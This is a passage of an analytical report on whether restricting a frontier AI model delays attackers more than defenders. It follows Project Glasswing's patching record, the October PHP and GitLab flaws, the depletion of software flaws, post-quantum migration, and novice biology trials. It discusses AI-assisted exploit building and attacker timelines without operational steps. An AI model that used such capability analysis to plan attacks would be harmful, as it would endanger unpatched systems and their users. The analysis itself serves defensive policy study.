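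### From a release date to working use

Access delay ends only when an actor can use the capability effectively, so it can last longer than the gap between two release dates. An attacker with new weights still needs hardware to run them, software that connects the model to other tools, and enough skill to choose a target and recognise when the model is wrong. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, but attackers can rent it, so this requirement may add more expense than delay.

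Even once a substitute model is available, people may need more time to acquire the skill to use it, especially if they are novices. The simulated networks start after the attacker has already got in and have no defenders, so a good score doesn't reflect some of the hardest parts of a real attack. But for experts the extra time can be short. One Anthropic researcher spent less than an hour of attention over a day while GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. By late October, two months after the weights came out, a team at Epoch AI had used the model to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

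Defenders would have had some of this extra time even without the restriction. Suppose an attacker needs two months to learn to use a hosted model and three months to learn to use open weights. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, without effective safeguards, the attacker would have been ready on 7 June. With the restriction, the attacker is ready on 28 November, if we treat GLM-5.3 as an adequate substitute from 28 August. Defenders then have nearly eight months from the announcement to prepare, but the restriction added less than six of them. Practice with weaker open models could shorten the attacker's preparation, since much of the software and skill carries over to the next model.

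Leaks, theft and early access can cut the delay to almost nothing for whoever gets the model. Z.ai's staff and chosen partners had GLM-5.3 before the public did, and an intelligence service might have had something equivalent even earlier. The lag between public releases therefore mainly measures the delay for opportunistic attackers.

More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who made this observation, thinks it weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It is some evidence that attackers take longer to put a model to use than release dates suggest, or that few of them wanted this one. But victims may take months to discover a breach, and often cannot tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

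A developer can repeat the delay with each new model. As long as it keeps withholding its newest model and open models keep catching up five months later, attackers who rely on open models stay five months behind. But each capability is still delayed by only about five months, so defenders have only that long to prepare for it.

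## What defenders did with a head start in 2026

The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start from 7 April to 28 August 2026, if GLM-5.3 counts as an adequate substitute. The delay lowered total risk only if defenders used those months to fix vulnerabilities that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

### Who got the model

Anthropic ran the restricted release as a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

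In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, Anthropic explained why it wanted defenders of the most important software to get access first. Anthropic said that several developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no developer, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from over 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. A week later, Anthropic released a similar model to the public with safeguards. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out less than three months later. The same announcement said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such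 tools. About 200 organisations had them, though many of these write software that everyone else uses.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

When a model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, and check that nobody has already fixed it. They then report it privately to the software's maintainers, who design, test and publish a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

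Mythos Preview made the first step much faster. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical severity. The partners have published few details, so most of the evidence on what happened next comes from Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain them.

Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first figures from this scan in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and noted that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) published the later figures on 2 November.

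| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November candidates include findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

Work piled up first at the checking stage. By November, the six security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 candidates, or 17% of the total. They judged 6,009 of those (94%) to be real flaws, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many others.

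Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to check them.

Many defenders had no time to spare. In May several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the work of handling security reports for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. A small group of volunteers and contractors does this work. Between 1 July and mid-October they published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or were not vulnerabilities. Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one. The team uses AI to group reports and test claimed attacks, but a person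 still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch.

### How to read the patch count

In the November figures, 12% of the reported flaws had known patches. That share depends heavily on when the reports went out, so it doesn't show that maintainers fix only one flaw in eight. Suppose Anthropic reported 100 flaws a week for 20 weeks, and maintainers fixed each one exactly ten weeks later. At the end of week 20, only half of the reported flaws would have patches, even though all of them would eventually be fixed. Anthropic's policy is to give maintainers 90 days before publishing details, and many of the 5,087 reports were newer than that.

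The count also misses some fixes because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself. The total number of reports fell between October and November, although reporting had not stopped, because Anthropic (2026) stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated others and some that it had withdrawn.

We can get a better idea of patching speed from the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. By 2 November, maintainers had known about each of them for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches had been for these flaws, 61% would still have had no known patch. The unpatched share of real, distinct flaws could be considerably lower, because 1,129 of the early reports were unchecked and some were probably duplicates or false alarms. But some of the 629 patches must have been for later reports, which raises the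 early group's unpatched share. A large part of that group was probably still unpatched when GLM-5.3 came out.

In May, Anthropic made a more encouraging estimate that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably leaves out the other 455, which would include the flaws that take longest to fix.

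### Volunteers and companies that fix their own code

Companies with their own security staff did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic does not report how many of these Cloudflare fixed.

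Anthropic's business customers also moved fast, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. They patched about 700 a week, while the open-source count rose by about 23 a week between May and November. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the severity of the business flaws is unknown. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the fixing. A company can change its own code at once, but an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project usually has to report it privately and wait for volunteers.

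The 2,100 repairs made through Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on public sale, so they did not depend on early access to Mythos Preview. They count as a benefit of the restriction only to the extent that Project Glasswing prompted companies to start looking for flaws.

### Two sceptical reviews

The security company VulnCheck has repeatedly checked Anthropic's public records since April. After nearly five months, it found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its ledger, a public list of individual findings, showed only 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

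Garrity also doubts that more than 90% of the checked findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weak because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn even when it has only edited the details and created a new entry, and the security firms count a flaw as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. The gap between Anthropic's severity ratings and the maintainers' matters more. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than Anthropic's ratings imply, but the patches also prevented less harm.

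Epoch AI found in June that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was unclear on whether it was also much better at finding flaws. The number of newly recorded serious flaws among 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the AI tools he had used before.

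If older models could have found most of the same flaws, much of what Project Glasswing achieved came from money and attention, which defenders could have had without anyone restricting a model. The restriction would still have been useful for denying attackers Mythos Preview's greater skill at building exploits.

### Gold Eagle

The US government also tried to clear the backlog. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run the clearinghouse with volunteers from industry. An executive order of 2 June led to its creation. Gold Eagle works inside a platform that CISA already used to coordinate reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

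The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank flaws from several industries. It did not say how many had been fixed, and no count appears to have been published since. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the initiative mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, and that officials had not specified who would oversee it from day to day.

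In August, CISA introduced a Gold Eagle tool that spots duplicate vulnerability reports and helps validate them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). This could save maintainers some work, since they receive many duplicates, but somebody still has to write the patches. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, though they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

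### Black October

In the third week of October, so many critical flaws became public within a few days that commentators called it "Black October". One was in GitLab, which companies use to store and build their code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score and affected 12 years of releases. The two flaws that caused the most alarm were in PHP and, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

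The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could turn it into a working attack at the time, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

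Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos. In its account, the Foundation does not credit that scan with helping to uncover the danger. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for protecting open-source software. On 11 August Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The Foundation then made fixing it the top priority, and the patches came out on 21 October, ten weeks after the reports.

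PHP's maintainers therefore had early access to one of the best models and two years' notice of a possible problem, but they fixed it only after friendly researchers showed them that the attack worked. The researchers did this before any criminal is known to have used the attack, which is the purpose of a defender-first window. But the patch came almost eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

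The release was also disorderly. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and PHP brought its patches forward by a day. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack three days before the leak and four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so somebody outside the circle may already have known about the flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

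### A patch that nobody installs

Publishing a patch can increase the risk to anyone who doesn't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, argues that AI now makes this so fast that defenders should assume an exploit exists as soon as a patch is announced. Silcock is a software developer, not a security specialist, but the claim has some support. A team at Epoch AI turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates.

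Many PHP servers had no official patch to install, because the PHP project fixes only its four newest branches. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a count of about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported an older version, 59% of those that reported any version. Nobody had confirmed how far back the flaws went, so some of these machines may not have been vulnerable.

Even careful operators can miss part of a repair. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, had already upgraded GitLab on their server when an attacker tried to break in. They then discovered that the upgrade had not fixed the flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab is written in, and rebuilt the server.

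Belonging to Project Glasswing did not guarantee safety either. Attackers used the PHP flaws against Palo Alto Networks products whose management pages customers had left open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). A launch partner can scan its own code thoroughly and still depend on a flawed component that others maintain and on customers who configure its products badly.

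### Was AI responsible?

AI helped to find the PHP flaws. Silcock reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the security company Wiz, which also reported the problem in August, used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So defenders had found some of the flaws that became public in Black October, and the number of critical flaws announced that week is a poor measure of harm.

The evidence that attackers used AI is weaker. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated summary of a newsletter, reports that Microsoft linked one compromise to a China-aligned group using an AI-driven hacking framework. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) mentions a CrowdStrike investigation of AI-linked activity against more than 200 organisations. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows that attackers used AI against PHP. DiMolfetta's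 *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (2026) reported on 27 October that even the number of successful break-ins in the PHP attacks was unclear when US agencies were ordered to fix the flaws within days.

Some breach responders ran out of capacity. The Israeli company Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that Sygnia turned away as many victims that day as in the first six months of the year, and that it saw three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier. Other firms saw about as many attacks as the year before. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, found that false alarms were adding to the strain.

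Nathan Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected existing trends to accelerate and cause more incidents, without a sudden change in risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this after Black October, though he admits to being nervous. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He points out that a flaw is only one step in an attack, since a Firefox exploit, for example, harms nobody until a victim visits a malicious page.

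His argument depends partly on GLM-5.3 having caused little visible damage since August. But by August defenders had been patching for almost five months, and the same weights might have done more damage in April. So we cannot tell from the limited damage visible through September whether the delay was unnecessary or effective.

### What the head start bought

The head start probably prevented some harm. Mozilla and other companies repaired hundreds of flaws before a comparable open model existed, and volunteers repaired hundreds more, though not all in time. The gains were largest where an organisation had paid staff and controlled its own code, and smallest where a few volunteers received reports faster than they could handle them. For much of the delay, flaws remained unchecked or unfixed. More money for maintainers might have improved safety as much as another month or two of restriction.

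How much harm it prevented is unknown, because a repaired flaw matters only if attackers would have found and used it. One way to estimate this would be to run GLM-5.3 against two versions of the same programs, as people were running them on 7 April and on 28 August, and to count the working attacks on each. If the later versions were much harder to break, defences had improved during the delay. (How long such a gain lasts depends on whether flaws run out.)

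That test would still not show whether early access caused the improvement. To find out, researchers would need to compare projects that had Mythos Preview with similar projects that had the same money and staff but only public models. They could compare the organisations that joined in April with those that joined in June, over the eight weeks when only the first group had the model. Anthropic chose its partners for their importance, so the groups would differ from the start. A fair comparison would need to account for those differences and track installed patches and actual breaches for each group.

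## Which dangers shrink with time: software, encryption and biology

The repairs defenders made in 2026 lower risk for long only if attackers can't easily find other flaws. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether fixing flaws uses up the supply. Encryption is a clearer case, because engineers can replace a weak method and switch it off. In biology, there is no supply of flaws to use up and no old method to switch off.

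### Do flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for software flaws makes anyone safer. A flaw that a friendly researcher finds and keeps quiet about harms nobody until an attacker finds it too. If the researcher publishes a fix, every attacker learns where the flaw is, and many users install the patch late or never. So the search reduces harm only if attackers would have found the same flaws, or if it leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find.

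Rescorla tested the second condition with records of reported flaws. If fixing flaws left significantly fewer in a program, people should find fewer as the program ages. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers find ten of them at random each year. If defenders fix 100, attackers will still find about nine a year. If the program had only 200 flaws, fixing 100 would cut the number attackers find from ten a year to about five. Rescorla's argument depends on real programs being closer to the first example.

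His data did not reveal a decline, but that does not show that there was none. When a reader objected in 2004 that researchers and attackers tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla called this "certainly an open question which hasn't received enough study".

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment concluded that flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, were running out. He later added a note that a larger data set showed the decline starting later and going more slowly than he had estimated.

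That larger data set comes from *Milk or Wine* (2006), in which Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for 7.5 years and 15 versions and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. They needed to separate old code from new because a growing program can produce a steady stream of reports even while its old parts get safer. They called code "foundational" if it dated from before the first version they studied and nobody had changed it since. By the end, 61% of the code was foundational, and 62% of the reported flaws had been there since that first version.

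Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less and less often, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of a foundational flaw was at least 2.6 years from the start of the study. If the supply shrinks exponentially, k, the rate of time-driven improvement, is at most 0.27 a year. At that rate, the five months that the Mythos Preview restriction lasted would have removed about 10% of the old flaws.

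Later studies mostly support them, at least for well-maintained software. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. Both programs became more secure, but their developers did not necessarily write safer new code. The result may not carry over to other software. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no consistent rise or fall in security bugs across projects, although some had strong trends up or down.

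All of these studies count reported flaws, and the number reported depends on how hard people look. A decline could mean that the flaws are running out or that researchers have lost interest.

### What a stronger tool does to the supply

Firefox had been getting safer for years by the measure Shi and colleagues used. But in 2026 Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version. Until then, only the flaws that people could find with their existing tools had been getting rarer.

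The same model found one minor flaw in curl, which its maintainer had already checked with other AI tools. One case proves little, but we would expect this result if thorough searches with similar tools had already found nearly all the flaws those tools can find.

Software in general may never run out of flaws, but a given model can probably find only a limited number in code that doesn't change. If defenders use that model thoroughly before attackers get an equivalent, the attackers will find much less. The gain lasts until somebody builds a model that can find flaws the earlier one missed, and then defenders have to search again.

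AI also weakens Rescorla's argument about rediscovery. Human researchers have different habits and specialities, so two of them may well find different flaws in the same program. Models trained on much the same material may find the same flaws more often. In August, a security firm and OpenAI reported the same underlying PHP flaw on the same day. The more often defenders and attackers find the same flaws, the more useful each repair is, and the less likely a flaw is to stay secret until it is repaired.

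### New code and machines that nobody updates

Developers keep adding flaws while others remove them. Let N be the number of findable flaws, b the number that new code adds each year, and f the rate at which maintainers remove existing ones. Then

dN/dt = b − fN,

and N settles at b/f. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, gains 100 a year and loses them at a rate of 25% a year. The number falls towards 400. A delay lowers risk while the number is falling, but once it has settled, another year of delay gains nothing.

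AI could raise or lower this number. If developers use it to write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, N settles at 1,200, more than the program had at the start. If AI also triples the rate of repair, N returns to 400. Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of new or altered OpenBSD code, or about one per 30,000 lines. Few projects are as careful as OpenBSD, and AI-written code could be better or worse. Developers can use a model to check new code before releasing it, which would lower b.

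Repairs also don't protect machines that nobody updates, such as the many servers whose PHP version was too old to get October's patches. The danger to these machines may even grow with time, since attackers can learn from each patch for a newer version. Their owners have to replace or disconnect them, and giving maintainers another year with the best model doesn't make owners do that.

### Encryption is a finite job

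Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, methods that a large quantum computer could break. Engineers are replacing them with post-quantum methods designed to withstand such machines.

To retire a method, engineers have to find every system that uses it, install a replacement and switch off the old one. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists the places to look, including network protocols, software libraries, security hardware, the certificates that prove a website's identity, and individual applications. The list is long but finite, and once nobody uses RSA, a new way to break it threatens only messages that somebody recorded earlier.

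Encryption is therefore like the power plants in the arithmetic of delay, where each year of delay removed a year of exposure as long as the replacement stayed on schedule.

### What AI found in 2026

AI has made the schedule more urgent. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key.

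NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that have extra algebraic structure. On 30 November, Anthropic reported finding a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time. If an attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it takes n to the power log₂ n steps, which is quasi-polynomial, the same doubling raises the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Enlarging the lattice therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

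The real attack needs far more operations than this formula suggests. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work two weeks before its release, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations and are still far from practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the comparison with a growing n doesn't apply to them directly. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

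CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and called for a faster transition.

The more serious discovery has not been published. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". It was unclear whether they meant the lattice papers until 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The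 companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

They haven't named the affected methods either. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The official guidance does not go that far, and Matishak and Martin report that it allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet migrate.

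### Keeping a mathematical discovery secret

Withholding these methods is an access delay, but it differs from withholding a model because a thief needs no data centre to use a stolen proof, and a few sentences might be enough to pass on the main idea. Researchers everywhere also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which can be a valuable hint in mathematics. But if the companies had kept quiet, few organisations would have hurried to replace anything. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

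*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for holding back details of such results while people assess them and prepare, but against slowing the research. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

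Toner's adaptation buffer helps explain why it can be right both to do the research and to withhold its details. Defenders have more time to prepare because the research warns them earlier and withholding the details delays widespread availability. If American laboratories stopped the research, they would lose that warning, and a rival could still find the attack just as soon. Goldwasser's argument would be weaker if everyone could agree to stop, or if the research often leaked.

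The warning has already led companies to plan earlier post-quantum migrations, even without any known attack. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

### Deadlines, and who will miss them

Governments are moving more slowly. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (The Hacker News, 2026). Matishak and Martin write that agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest. Military and intelligence systems follow separate rules, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for them must use quantum-resistant methods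 from 1 January 2027.

The National Security Agency also told operators to sort through equipment that they cannot patch. The date when the danger ends is probably least certain for this equipment. A company that runs its own servers can switch encryption methods with an update, but some devices have the old method built into the hardware and stay in service for decades. A security executive whom Otto quotes expects the most trouble in critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. A delay until 2028 would give Cloudflare time to finish its migration, but a small water utility might have completed very little of its own by then.

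The replacement could fail too. According to the cr.yp.to blog (June 2026), attacks have so weakened ideal lattices, which are closely related to the lattices behind the NIST standards, that no expert would now choose them as a foundation for security. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) raises the broader worry that AI might overturn the unproven assumptions behind all public-key encryption. If that happened, there might be no safe public-key method to move to, and people would have to share keys in advance by some other route.

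So the work of replacing each method has a known end, but encryption in general may keep needing replacements. CIRG recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, standardising more alternatives, and building systems so that engineers can replace any method quickly. Quick replacement would shorten every later migration, so it remains useful even if ML-KEM eventually fails.

### Data that attackers have already copied

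Replacing an encryption method protects future messages but not those an adversary has already recorded. Matishak and Martin report that the National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt once they can.

Suppose an adversary records the same amount of traffic every year, has done so for at least ten years, and finds each message useful for ten years after it was sent. Let M be the year in which the migration ends and T the year in which the adversary can first decrypt. The adversary can then read

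10 + M − T

years' worth of messages that are still useful, until this reaches zero. If the adversary succeeds two years before the migration ends, it reads twelve years' worth. If it succeeds on the day the migration ends, it still reads ten. Only if it takes ten years longer does it get nothing.

Delaying the ability to break current encryption by a year protects one year's worth of secrets, because the oldest recorded messages go out of date before anyone can read them. Moving to new encryption a year sooner protects the same amount. Neither protects a secret that never goes out of date, such as the name of an informant whose family could still suffer for it. By contrast, an adversary gains little from recording digital signatures, because a forged signature works only on a system that still accepts the old method.

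### Biology has no stock to exhaust

Nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen the way a vendor patches a server. Vaccines come closest, but each one protects against only one disease or a few related ones, and that protection can fade. Most countries had stopped routine smallpox vaccination by the early 1980s, after the disease was gone, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine. If somebody brought smallpox back, the world would be more vulnerable to it now than it was when vaccination stopped.

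Most other defences need people to keep running them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But someone has to update the list, and an attacker may be able to order from a single company that skips the check. Laboratories can look for new pathogens in wastewater or in samples from travellers, but only while someone funds the tests. Ordinary protective masks expire in storage. Some improvements do last, such as better ventilation in buildings, reusable respirators and knowledge of how to make vaccines faster.

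Time alone therefore does little to reduce the hazard. Suppose a biodefence programme takes three years to build and then halves a hazard of 0.02 a year. Withholding a dangerous model for those three years avoids three years at the higher rate, which lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.06. If a later government lets the programme lapse for six years, the hazard rises from 0.01 back to 0.02 a year, which adds 0.06 and cancels the gain. This is a realistic concern because biodefence budgets have lapsed before.

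### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Delaying a model matters only if the model would help someone do harm. The best direct test in biology is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, the trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. The groups started with nearly the same experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale.

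AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks (about 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet group). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The result is reassuring about those models and those people, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a one-quarter reduction to a more than 2.5-fold increase.

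Results differed on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not the increase in accuracy.) AI made no real difference on one test, which required long written answers about virology. The two studies are compatible, because a novice can get a correct answer from a model and still contaminate the cells. Practical skill may have been the main obstacle in 2025. If so, good scores on written tests would be a poor reason to restrict a model.

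Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Their trial cannot show whether a current model could help a novice overcome the practical obstacles, or how much it would help a trained biologist, who has the manual skills. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, and a trial that takes months may be out of date by the time it is published.

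### The three dangers compared

| | What lowers the hazard | How long it takes | Does the gain last? | What delay cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the patches | Days or weeks for a company's own code; at least 2.6 years for half the old flaws in OpenBSD | Until stronger models or new code bring more flaws | Machines that nobody updates |
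| Encryption | Replacing weak methods everywhere | Until 2027 for the fastest companies, and 2030 to 2035 for US agencies | Yes, unless the new method also fails | Long-lived secrets that adversaries have already copied |
| Biology | Screening, detection, protective equipment and vaccines | Probably years, depending on funding | Mostly only while someone pays for upkeep | Defences that nobody builds or maintains |

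## Whether restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Defenders need tools to improve their defences during a delay, and the restricted model may be one of them. Suppose a developer withholds a hacking model for a year. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model or build an equivalent in three months, while a hospital's security team waits the full year. For the remaining nine months, the restriction would protect the hospital from amateurs but leave it worse equipped against the intelligence service.

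### How quickly each side finds a substitute

Commey's model has sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. The defenders are the many organisations and volunteers that protect software without special access. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute during a restriction at a rate (λS) of 0.95 a year, and defenders at a rate (λD) of 0.70. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, so it is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and about 1.43 for defenders.

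If the developer released the model to everyone immediately, nobody would wait. Under a restriction, a group still lacks a substitute at time t with probability exp(−λt). Discounting later years at rate ρ multiplies this by exp(−ρt). Adding up over all future times gives the access time that the restriction costs the group:

∫ exp(−λt) · exp(−ρt) dt = 1/(λ + ρ).

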